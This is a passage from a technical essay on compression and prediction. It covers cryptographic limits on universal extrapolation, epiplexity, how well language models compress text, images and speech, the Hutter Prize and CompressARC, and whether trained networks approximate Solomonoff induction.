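| Merged blocks | $n^2 s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ | $10^{14}$ | polynomial in $t$ |

Any universal predictor, even with unlimited time, needs at least about $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ symbols, which is 110,000 in the example. The gap between $10^6$ and $10^{14}$ may be due only to a weakness in the proof. Goldberg and colleagues list closing it as an open problem. For a fixed $\delta$, the version with unmerged blocks already runs in polynomial time with the best possible sequence length, up to a constant factor.

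### The conflict with cryptography

If complexity could be estimated as the theorem assumes, the estimator could break every cipher, because it could tell encrypted streams from random bits. Anyone who trusts encrypted web traffic should therefore expect the theorem's conditions to be false.

In 1995, Impagliazzo named several possible worlds that current mathematics can't rule out. In "Heuristica", some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, but only on rare inputs. The estimator exists in that world. In "Pessiland", some such problems are also hard on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions, so cryptographers can't use the hardness. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) call Pessiland "a wonderland for machine learning" because universal extrapolation solves many learning tasks there.

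If secure cryptography exists, much weaker goals than universal extrapolation are also out of reach. Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks by difficulty. In the easiest, a learner sees labelled examples from a randomly chosen circuit of moderate size and has to predict new labels slightly better than chance, on average over circuits and inputs. No efficient learner can do this when the circuits compute pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and look random to anyone without it. For a truly random function, earlier examples carry no information about the value at a new input. A learner that beat chance on the keyed function could therefore distinguish it from a random one, which would break the cryptography.

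The practical success of machine learning doesn't contradict this impossibility result, which concerns guarantees that cover every circuit of a given size. Nobody has shown that deployed learning systems meet such guarantees or break standard ciphers.

### Efficient compressors and efficient predictors

Arithmetic coding turns an efficient predictor into an efficient compressor if the predictor gives a probability for each next symbol. A program that only generates samples is not enough for this. Goldberg and colleagues consider a source that picks a random seed, expands it with a pseudorandom generator, and outputs the result followed by the seed. Sampling from this source is easy, but predicting the seed from the generator's output would mean breaking the generator.

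The order of the data affects the total loss of an efficient predictor, though not of an unlimited one. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the expanded string has a million. A predictor with unlimited time that is given the source loses 256 bits in total in either order. An efficient one also loses 256 bits if the seed comes first, because it can then compute the rest. If the seed comes last, it loses about 1,000,256 bits.

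Forecasting by comparing the compressed lengths of candidates is efficient if the compressor is fast and there are not too many candidates, such as labels or tokens. The forecasts have a guarantee only if the compressor's average length is close to the best possible for the source. A long continuation can be predicted one short block at a time, but then the compressor must compress each block well given the blocks before it.

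A sequence can have a short description as a whole even when its parts have no short descriptions that run fast. The encrypted stream has a description of 3,000 bits. But if we divide the stream into 20-bit blocks, the shortest fast descriptions of each block given the earlier ones total close to a million bits. The earlier blocks determine the key, but no fast program can recover it from them, and including the key in a block's description would take more bits than the block itself.

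Describing data piecewise in this way is known as prequential compression. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, for any source of bits, an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit to any fixed accuracy, at nearly all positions, if and only if the expected lengths of the fast piecewise descriptions add up to little more than the source's entropy. The theorem needs no unproven assumption and doesn't require an algorithm that finds the descriptions. The predictor receives the completed blocks as advice, so the context is never longer than one short block. It can run random programs until one of them reproduces the context, which takes roughly a million attempts for 20 bits.

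The proof provides a single family of algorithms that succeeds on every source for which some efficient predictor exists, with at most a polynomial slowdown relative to that predictor. In principle, this makes it unnecessary to search for a clever predictor. However, the guarantee covers only single bits or blocks of fixed length, and Hirahara and Nanashima concede that a huge constant factor may make the method too slow to use.

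### Measuring the structure that a bounded learner can extract

Time-bounded complexity classes the encrypted stream as highly regular, although a bounded learner gets nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure. They consider programs $P$ that can both generate samples and compute probabilities within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises a two-part code for random data $X$:

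$$P^* = \arg\min_P \Big\{\text{length}(P) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

The length of $P^*$ is the "epiplexity" of the data, and the expected log loss of $P^*$ is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture structure, while time-bounded entropy is meant to capture whatever looks random to an observer with the same limit on computing time.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers. A million-bit stream generated from a random key therefore counts as about a million bits of noise. Proving that high-epiplexity data exist is harder. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, this lower bound is only about 20 bits, up to a constant,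 and the proof doesn't exhibit such a source.

The definition limits the model's running time, but not the time it takes to find the model. In the theorem about generators, the key is random, so no single program can contain it. Once the key is fixed, the data are one particular string, and the best program under the definition stores the key. The epiplexity then includes 256 bits that no feasible learner could extract. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition could instead allow only models that a given training procedure can reach. This would remove the problem but make the measure depend on the procedure.

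Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from real networks in two ways, both of which depend on training. The simpler method measures the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the area is zero, and on a trivial pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final level and declines in a straight line over a billion tokens, the area is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. This method separates structure from noise only heuristically. A more rigorous method, which encodes a student network trained on data from a teacher network, usually gives smaller values but ranks data sets similarly. Finzi and colleagues report that higher estimates go with better performance on new kinds of tasks, but they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee it, because the structure a model learns may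 be irrelevant to the task.

A computationally bounded learner can also benefit from learning more than the program that generated the data contains. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in a few lines. A predictor with enough time would run the rules, but one without enough time does better by learning which shapes persist, how they move and what happens when they collide. Describing all this can take much more space than the rules. The shortest program for the data may therefore be a poor guide to what a successful bounded model contains.

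### What a capable but bounded inductor can and cannot do

If current ciphers are sound, no physical system, however intelligent, will predict the encrypted stream from the stream alone. So an argument that assumes a sufficiently capable system will find any short, fast program behind its data also needs a premise about how hard that program is to find. The restriction to the stream alone matters in practice, because a system that finds the key in a stray file or discovers a flaw in the cipher can predict every later bit.

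Hardness results of this kind show that no efficient learner can predict certain sources, even though short, fast programs generate them, but they don't show that ordinary data are unlearnable. Cryptographers design ciphers to be such sources. Partial progress on a good cipher doesn't improve prediction, because a key with 255 of its 256 bits right produces a stream that looks unrelated to the correct one. With weather, by contrast, a crude model of the atmosphere gives forecasts that beat guessing, and a better model improves them. Even when chaos makes the exact state unpredictable, a learner can find out how often each kind of state occurs.

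Some restricted classes of rules have been proven to be learnable efficiently or nearly so. In 2016, Marco Carmosino and colleagues showed, without unproven assumptions, how to learn a class of shallow circuits in slightly more than polynomial time. Their result applies when the learner can request the label of any input it chooses and has to do well only on uniformly random inputs. There is no comparable theorem for text or images, so how much of their structure a bounded learner can find has to be measured.

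## How well language models compress

One way to measure how much structure a network has found in ordinary data is to compress new data with it and measure the file size. A trained language model gives a probability to every next token, so an arithmetic coder can use it without extra training. The file size is then almost exactly the model's log loss on the text.

### Whether the weights count

The receiver can't decode the file without the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the size of the weights to the size of the file. Ignoring the decoder's size would make compression trivial, because a decoder that contained the whole text could reproduce it from a single bit. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes.

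However, the sender has to transmit the weights only once, no matter how many files follow. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights out of the compressed size because their share becomes negligible once the model has compressed enough text. With a sequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. Fabrice Bellard's compressor NNCP works this way. The sender and receiver both train its network of 187 million weights as they go, so the receiver has to repeat the entire training to decode the file.

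Whether to include the model's weights in the compressed size depends on the question. The size without the weights shows how well a trained model predicts new data. The total shows whether the model and the data together have a short description, which is what matters for arguments based on Occam's razor.

### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia in August 2006. The purse was originally €50,000, and entrants had to compress a file of 100 megabytes (MB) to less than 18 MB (KurzweilAI, *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, 2006). In February 2020, Hutter raised the purse to €500,000 and switched to enwik9, a file of one billion characters. That is roughly as much as a person can read in a lifetime, according to Bowery's *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (2020).

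According to *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, an entry that beats the record by 3 per cent wins 3 per cent of the prize money. The total includes the size of the program, which must finish within about 50 hours without a graphics processor. In April 2026, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of about 110 MB, held by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. By comparison, gzip compresses the same file to 323 MB.

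Orav and Knoll's program, *fx2-cmix*, won the Hutter Prize in October 2024. It combines the predictions of many small models, which learn as they work through the file. The changes from the previous winner include some language processing, a different way of handling the dictionary and a new order for the Wikipedia articles.

These rules exclude large pretrained models, because 55 million weights would take up 110 MB on their own. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a pretrained network, but its weights occupy only 23,002 bytes. NNCP beats the record by compressing enwik9 to about 107 MB, but it exceeds the limits on computing resources. Critics object that we can learn little about current AI from a contest over one fixed gigabyte, since large models get their abilities by learning from far more data. Entrants can also tune their programs to this particular file, as some did by reordering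 its articles.

### A text model on pictures and speech

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) tested much larger models on three 1 GB files: enwik9, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The models could read only short inputs, so the researchers cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original. The first four rows show standard compressors working on whole files. Of these, PNG is designed for images and FLAC for audio.

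| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

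Not counting the size of its weights, Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data was mainly text. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent of the original size for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, but the ranking is the same.

Chinchilla's weights stay fixed during compression, so it has to pick up the regularities of each image or recording from the part it has already read. Delétang and colleagues found that its compression improves as it reads more of the image or recording. The small network, trained only on 100 MB of Wikipedia, could not adapt and more than doubled the size of the images and speech. A universal predictor would also adapt to unfamiliar data, but this alone is weak evidence that Chinchilla resembles one.

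Counting the weights reverses the result, since Chinchilla and its compressed text together take up 140 times as much space as the original. Chinchilla saves 147 MB per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text to make up for the size of its weights. Llama 2 is a tenth of the size and saves almost as much per gigabyte, so it breaks even after about 100 GB. Chinchilla would not save more overall than Llama 2 until each had compressed about 21,000 GB.

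Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so part of its result on text may come from memory. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) tested a compressor built on a language model, using a document published after the model's training data ends. The compressor reduced the document to 0.723 bits per byte, about 9 per cent of its original size, not counting the model's weights. Tacconelli takes this to confirm that memorisation does not explain the gains. A single document could be unusually easy to predict, but the result shows that a language model can compress text well without having seen it.

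The image result has a narrower basis because the photographs were greyscale. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are many limitations to the obvious way of extending the method to colour, which is to treat the red, green and blue values as three separate greyscale images. One problem is that the three images closely resemble each other, and compressing them separately makes no use of that resemblance.

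### Small networks with their weights counted

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for a network small enough to beat standard compressors even when its weights count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 165 GB of raw bytes. Their seven training sets covered text, images and audio separately, in pairs and all together. The networks' weights took up 0.8 to 40.3 MB, so for a 1 GB test file they added at most about 4 percentage points to the compression ratio (compressed size as a share of original size).

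The test files came from different sources than the training data. For example, the training text was mostly Wikipedia articles, patents and books, while the test text came from Reddit posts. The table shows the best results, again as percentages of the original size. JPEG-XL is a modern image format that can also compress without loss.

| Test data | Small transformer | NNCP | gzip | LZMA2 | Best specialised format |
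|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48.7 | 50.9 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 53.8 (FLAC) |
| Images | 28.5 | 28.1 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) |
| Text | 21.7 | 20.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 | none tested |

The small transformers beat gzip and LZMA2 on all three types of data, and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract also claims that they beat JPEG-XL, but the detailed results contradict this. Among image formats, the transformers beat only the older PNG and JPEG 2000, which reached 42.6 and 39.0 per cent.

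These results hold only for types of data that were in the training set. A network trained only on text failed to beat the standard compressors on images or speech. Adding one type of data to the training set did not improve compression of another. A network trained on 33 GB of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text and an equal amount of images or audio. But a network trained on all the types compressed each almost as well as a network trained only on that type.

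Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues see a qualitative difference here between small and very large models. Chinchilla's performance on images fits that view, but Chinchilla loses its advantage when the compressed size includes its weights. No network in either study beat the standard formats on an unfamiliar type of data with its weights included. A large model may have learned a general method for adapting to new data, but 1 GB of images is far too little for that method to save more space than its own description takes up.

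The networks are also very slow. The best one took more than five days to compress the gigabyte of text, compared with 102 seconds for gzip, and decompression takes even longer.

### Compressing a single puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a program that learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual reasoning. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, followed by a grid whose partner is missing. The solver has two attempts to produce the missing grid with every cell correct.

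The shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything allowed in place of the missing grid, would probably use the hidden rule, because the rule shortens the description of the known grids. It would then also apply the rule to the missing grid, since filling that grid in some other way would take extra instructions.

Finding the shortest program is infeasible, so Liao and Gu restrict the search to programs of one form. Each program draws random numbers and feeds them to a small network, which gives a probability for every colour in every cell. Besides the network, the description of the puzzle has two parts. The first steers the random numbers towards useful values, and takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their learned distribution and a standard bell curve. The second corrects the network's output to match the known grids, and takes as many bits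 as the network's log loss on those grids. Both lengths change smoothly as the network's weights change, so ordinary training can reduce their sum. CompressARC reads its answer from the network's output for the missing grid, without ever writing out the compressed puzzle.

CompressARC trains for about 20 minutes on each puzzle. It solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the easier training puzzles. A standard image network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation set. Systems that use more outside knowledge did better on similar sets. A brute-force search through possible rules reached 40 per cent, and OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet-scale data, reached 87.5 per cent in 2024.

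In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the centre. Liao and Gu found that only 4 of the 18 parts of the random inputs still carried information after training. One of these paired each direction with a colour, and others marked the positions of the lines between the boxes. In some other runs, one of the four parts lost its information during training, and CompressARC then usually failed to solve the puzzle.

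CompressARC cannot count, rotate or reflect shapes, repeat an operation many times, or tell whether a shape is connected. It can extend patterns over short distances but not long ones. Liao and Gu attribute its abilities to layers they designed by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. They also built in the assumption that swapping colours or turning the grids should make no difference.

The network's 76,000 weights do not count towards the description length either. At 16 bits each, they come to 1.2 million bits, whereas writing out a grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours takes about 3,000 bits. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless" and think that counting the weights might improve the results. With the weights included, the description is far longer than the puzzle, so CompressARC does not literally find a short program. Its success is still striking for a system that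 sees only a few examples, but it must come from limiting the information in the inputs to a network that already suits this kind of puzzle.

### Does compression measure intelligence?

The organisers of the Hutter Prize say that compressing well is "closely related to intelligence". Huang and colleagues tested this on 31 public language models. They measured intelligence by average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and had each model compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, around 100 million characters of each. Models split text into tokens differently, so they compared bits per character rather than bits per token.

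Scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line. The models came from different organisations and differed in design, so this was stronger evidence of the relationship than earlier comparisons within a single family of models.

Contamination can distort the benchmark scores in this comparison, because a model that has seen the test questions during training scores higher than its ability warrants. Huang and colleagues checked for this by testing whether models predicted even the least predictable words of the questions suspiciously well. Alibaba's Qwen models did on two mathematics benchmarks, and they also scored above the line, so the researchers left them out of the fit for mathematics. Leaving out outliers makes any correlation look better, but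 the prediction test gave a separate reason to exclude these models. The researchers kept DeepSeek's coding models in the fit, although these also scored above the line, because they had no reliable way to test their suspicion about the training data.

The shape of the relationship is less certain. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models a little extra training to make the comparison fairer, measured compression on new code from GitHub, and found a logarithmic relationship instead of a linear one. On a simple logarithmic curve, going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits per character raises the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2. A short stretch of such a curve looks straight, so the two studies may disagree less than their titles suggest.

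A correlation across models also doesn't show that better compression causes better performance, because larger models with more training data tend to be better at both. Reordering Wikipedia's articles makes the compressed file smaller, but there's no reason to expect it to improve a program's reasoning. Performance on tasks can also improve while bits per character get worse. Developers fine-tune models as assistants to make them more useful, but this makes them worse at predicting arbitrary text, which is why Huang and colleagues excluded such models.

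Another objection is that most of the bits in a compressed text record surface details such as the choice of words, names and layout, like the bits that record leaves in the video file. Suppose a model needs 700 bits to encode a page of 1,000 characters that ends with the one-digit answer to a hard problem. Knowing the answer saves at most 3.3 bits compared with guessing among the ten digits, which is less than half a per cent of the total. A model that can't solve the problem could save as much by predicting punctuation slightly better.

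Defenders reply that these easy savings run out. Once a model predicts spelling and grammar about as well as possible, it can improve only by learning harder regularities, including how to solve the problem. Small differences in bits per character between good models may then reflect large differences in ability. This is plausible for models trained on the same broad mixture of text, but the choice of test text matters. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Compression therefore works better as a test of a particular skill, on text that calls for that skill, than as a single measure of general intelligence.

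Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the link between short descriptions and generalisation. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) treats a hypothesis as a constraint on which combinations of inputs and outputs can occur, and defines its weakness as the number of combinations it allows. Suppose several hypotheses give the right outputs for all the examples seen so far, and every larger task that contains these examples is equally likely. Each additional combination a hypothesis allows doubles the number of tasks it fits, so the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to generalise, regardless of its length. In Bennett's tests on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

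The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which resembles the premise of the no-free-lunch theorems that Rathmanner and Hutter reject. If tasks with short rules are more common in the world, the proof doesn't apply. The experiments don't need this assumption, but they cover small arithmetic problems and compare single hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor averages over many programs. A language model gives probabilities, so spreading them over too many outcomes increases its log loss. Bennett's test included neither the averaging nor this penalty.

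Bennett accepts that simple hypotheses often generalise well in practice. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he argues this is because efficient systems, including those shaped by natural selection, tend to express weak constraints in short forms. If he is right, compression could still be a useful sign of ability, but making a hypothesis shorter without making it weaker would not help it generalise.

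## Whether trained networks approximate universal induction

A language model trained mainly on text can adapt to a photograph while compressing it. Solomonoff's predictor would also adapt, but so would many narrower predictors, so this ability doesn't show that the model approximates universal induction. Three claims need separate evidence: that ordinary networks favour simple functions, that suitable training can bring a network close to universal prediction, and that today's language models already approximate it.

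### Log loss over many tasks

Suppose that each training sequence comes from a hidden task, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. The training procedure picks task $\tau$ with probability $w(\tau)$, draws a sequence $x$ from it, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the log loss. The network sees the sequence but not the name of the task. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, its expected loss is

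$$L(\theta) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x)}\Big]$$

Drawing a task and then a sequence from it is the same as drawing a sequence from the mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\,\tau(x)$. The loss therefore equals the entropy of $\xi$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from $\xi$. Training can't change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only if the network's probabilities match those of $\xi$. So the best network is the Bayesian mixture of all the tasks, with their frequencies in the training data as prior weights.

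Dividing the mixture's probability for a longer sequence by its probability for the part already seen gives the forecast for the next symbol $a$:

$$\xi(a\mid x)=\sum_\tau w(\tau\mid x)\,\tau(a\mid x),\qquad w(\tau\mid x)=\frac{w(\tau)\,\tau(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

Suppose nine in ten training sequences come from a fair coin and the rest from a two-headed one. After five heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 10 to 78 per cent, and the best forecast for another head is 89 per cent. If the two coins had been equally common in training, the forecast would be 98 per cent. The network can adapt its forecasts without changing its parameters because it computes the update from each sequence it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is how a language model picks up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

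Trained networks come very close to the exact mixture on sources simple enough for it to be computed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews several experiments that show this. In one, networks learned to predict tosses of coins whose bias changed at unannounced times. Their total loss over 256 tosses differed from that of the exact algorithm by around a hundredth of a bit. In another, the internal state of a network trained on coin tosses matched the running counts of heads and tails that an exact Bayesian predictor keeps.

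The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. It also does not cover sequences that the training distribution never produces, where a network with perfect training loss could predict anything.

### Training on random programs

If the tasks are programs whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, a program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$, and the mixture that minimises log loss is Solomonoff's universal predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on data of this kind. Because some programs never halt, each one was stopped after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols, and it was given 200 memory cells. These limits make the target a time-bounded version of the universal prior, which in theory approaches the full prior as the limits rise.

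Grau-Moya and colleagues use a reference machine called BrainPhoque. Its seven instructions move along a tape, change the number stored there, jump, or write to the output. Most random programs for it do nothing interesting, but a better way of sampling programs raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They prove that changing the sampling distribution leaves the predictor universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program keeps a positive probability. The change has the same effect as switching to a different reference machine, so it can still alter early forecasts a great deal.

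They trained five architectures in three sizes on 64 million sequences per run. The architectures were transformers, plain recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. Besides the program data, they used two other sources for separate training runs:

| Training data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that depend on a varying number of earlier bits | Context tree weighting, the exact optimum | The largest transformer and LSTM match it |
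| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | True probabilities | The largest transformer does best |
| Outputs of random programs | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | All networks do better than the limit |

The match with context tree weighting is the strongest result, because the optimal forecasts are known exactly and even the networks' individual forecasts almost match them. But on sequences four times as long as the training sequences, the transformers failed, the LSTMs got somewhat worse, and the exact method was unaffected. So the transformers had learned to forecast sequences of 256 symbols correctly, but had not learned a procedure that works on longer ones.

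Nobody can compute the optimal loss on the program data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it. They took the program behind each output, removed redundant instructions, and used the shortened program's prior probability. The ideal predictor adds up the probabilities of all the programs with that output, so its loss could be far below the limit. The networks did better than the limit without seeing the program, which shows that they learned a good deal about the data but not how close they came to the ideal.

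The networks trained on random programs also had some success on the other two sources. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the bit sequences, although Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small. The baseline for the bit sequences was a predictor that guesses uniformly, which is easy to beat. A stronger test would compare training on random programs with training on simpler but equally varied data.

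Raising the limits on programs will eventually allow ciphers, since some are short and fast. If these ciphers are secure, no network of feasible size can match the ideal predictor on their output. This failure would barely affect the training loss, because randomly sampled programs are almost never working ciphers.

### From random programs to internet text

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Text from the internet comes from many different processes, including people doing arithmetic, writing code and playing games. They suggest that predicting this text amounts to training on a heavily biased but approximately universal mixture. Human text has a practical advantage over random programs because it gives high weight to the tasks people care about.

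A transformer trained on positions from 10 million chess games has been cited as evidence that log loss can teach a network a complicated algorithm. The positions were labelled with evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network does not search through moves, yet it solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, most of which require looking several moves ahead. Stockfish solved nearly all of them. This shows that a network can learn to approximate a lengthy computation. But Stockfish produced all the labels, so the experiment does not test how a network would weight many competing programs.

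One experiment they review counts against the Bayesian account. When the order of the observations carries no information, as with coin tosses, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts. After 5 heads in 8 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 60 per cent chance of heads. The following forecast will be 7/11 after a head and 6/11 after a tail, and 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only a perfectly trained network. That is correct, but it means the theory alone can't establish what an actual model does.

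A model's loss is the sum of the entropy of the source, the extra loss of the ideal mixture, and the gap between the mixture and the network. Nobody has a useful bound on that gap for a large model. Low average loss in training does not guarantee a small gap in every environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a network can have low average loss and still make large errors in rare environments.

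Several of the open problems in the review concern where a model's generality comes from. A model could succeed on a new task because its training data is so broad that the task is not really new, or because its architecture happens to extend patterns well. Models become able to compress unfamiliar types of data somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, but nobody has located the threshold or measured how it depends on the variety of the training tasks.

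It is also unknown whether short prompts could steer Solomonoff's predictor to any chosen task. In this account, a prompt is evidence that shifts the weights of the tasks in the mixture. For any single task in the mixture, some prompt will give it nearly all the weight, but usually no prompt can produce an even blend of two tasks, because more evidence tends to favour one of them.

### Learning from a collection of documents

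Solomonoff's predictor continues a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large collection of separate documents. One could join the documents into one long string, but their order might then look like a pattern. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proposes an ideal learner for collections. It starts with a prior weight $h(U)$ for every universal machine $U$, and each machine has its own universal predictor $P_U$. After a collection $X$ of documents, the forecast for a new document $x$ is

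$$P(x\mid X) \;\propto\; \sum_U h(U)\,P_U(X)\,P_U(x)$$

where $P_U(X)$ is the product of the probabilities that $P_U$ gives to the separate documents. The order of the documents makes no difference to a product. Machines on which the documents have short programs gain weight, so training becomes a gradual choice of reference machine.

Young proves that on single sequences this yields the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. For collections, the total extra loss compared with the true source of the documents is at most $\log_2(1/h)$ bits, where $h$ is the prior weight of the machine that represents the source. If that weight is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and there are a billion documents, the extra loss is at most a thousandth of a bit per document.

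The bound requires the source itself to be on the list of machines. Young suggests that a source missing from the list could count as a program on one of the universal machines. But each machine predicts every document from scratch, so that program's length would be added again for every document and the total would keep growing. Including non-universal machines in the list avoids the problem.

The proposal partly answers the objection that the reference machine is arbitrary, since the data now favour some machines over others. But someone still has to choose $h$, and a perverse choice can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. Young's paper contains no experiments. It cites a finding that language models train better when documents in the same batch cannot influence each other's predictions, which fits the theory, though the simpler explanation is that unrelated text interferes with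 prediction.

### Simplicity bias in ordinary networks

The priors discussed so far come from a network's training data. The architecture also contributes a prior, which researchers can measure in untrained networks. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output gives one answer for each of 128 possible input combinations, so it computes one of $2^{128}$ functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) set the parameters of such networks at random many times and recorded the 128 answers as a string. The fraction of random settings that produce a particular string estimates the prior probability of the corresponding function.

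Very simple functions came up repeatedly among the random networks. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$, and repeats would be extremely unlikely. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the new patterns in a string, and found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the two trends nearly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function from a simple class as one from a far larger complex class.

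They then trained networks on some of the 128 inputs. They could predict which functions the trained networks would compute by multiplying the measured prior by a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. So ordinary training behaved much like Bayesian updating from the random network's prior. When they started certain networks with much larger random parameters, small differences in the input grew from layer to layer, and most of the bias toward simple functions disappeared. These networks could still fit the training data, but they did worse on the remaining inputs when the true function was simple.

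This is good evidence that some common networks favour simple functions, and that this helps them generalise. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that such a bias is convenient for approximating Solomonoff induction with limited data. But the bias depends on the architecture and the starting parameters, and "simple" here does not mean having a short program. A very short program can compute whether the number of yes inputs is odd, but it is hard to train a network to do this in the usual way when there are many inputs.

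Minimum description length can measure simplicity in large trained networks. Stating the $d$ parameters of an ordinary statistical model precisely enough for $n$ observations takes about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. For one coin and 1,000 tosses this gives 5 bits, close to the 4.7 bits by which Laplace's rule did worse than the best-fitting bias on the record with 510 heads. In a network, many parameter settings compute almost the same function, so stating one of them can take far fewer bits. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces $d/2$ with a smaller number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient. The share of parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$.

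Suppose two parameters between 0 and 1 affect the output only through their product, which must be within 0.001 of zero. Stating both parameters to that precision would take 20 bits. But if either parameter is tiny, the other can be almost anything, so about 0.8 per cent of all pairs meet the requirement, and picking out this set takes only 7 bits.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the connection on Pythia, a family of public language models. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing the parameters less precisely, and compared the results with estimates of the learning coefficient. The estimates correlated closely with how far a model could be compressed, and for some methods the relationship was linear. A model's parameter file can therefore be much larger than a description of the model needs to be. *Binarized Neural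 Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) reports that, in small networks whose parameters take only two values, an estimate of the parameters' algorithmic complexity followed the training loss more closely than their entropy did.

These measurements concern the description of the network itself, so they do not show whether the network gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs when it predicts a new sequence.

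### Does low loss imply weighting by program length?

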